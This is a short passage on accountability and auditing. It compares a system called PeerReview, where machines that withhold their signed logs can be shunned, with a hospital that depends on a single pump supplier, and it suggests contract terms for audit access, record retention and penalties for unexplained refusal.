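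Signing a record does not give anyone the right to read it. In PeerReview, a machine that does not hand over its log remains under suspicion, and the others can stop dealing with it. A hospital may not be able to drop its only pump supplier so easily. It would do better to agree on audit terms with the supplier before the first order, including how long each side keeps its records, who may request which entries and how quickly the other must respond. The contract could also treat an unexplained refusal as a breach, so that the supplier would face a penalty for withholding a record even when nobody could prove what was in it.
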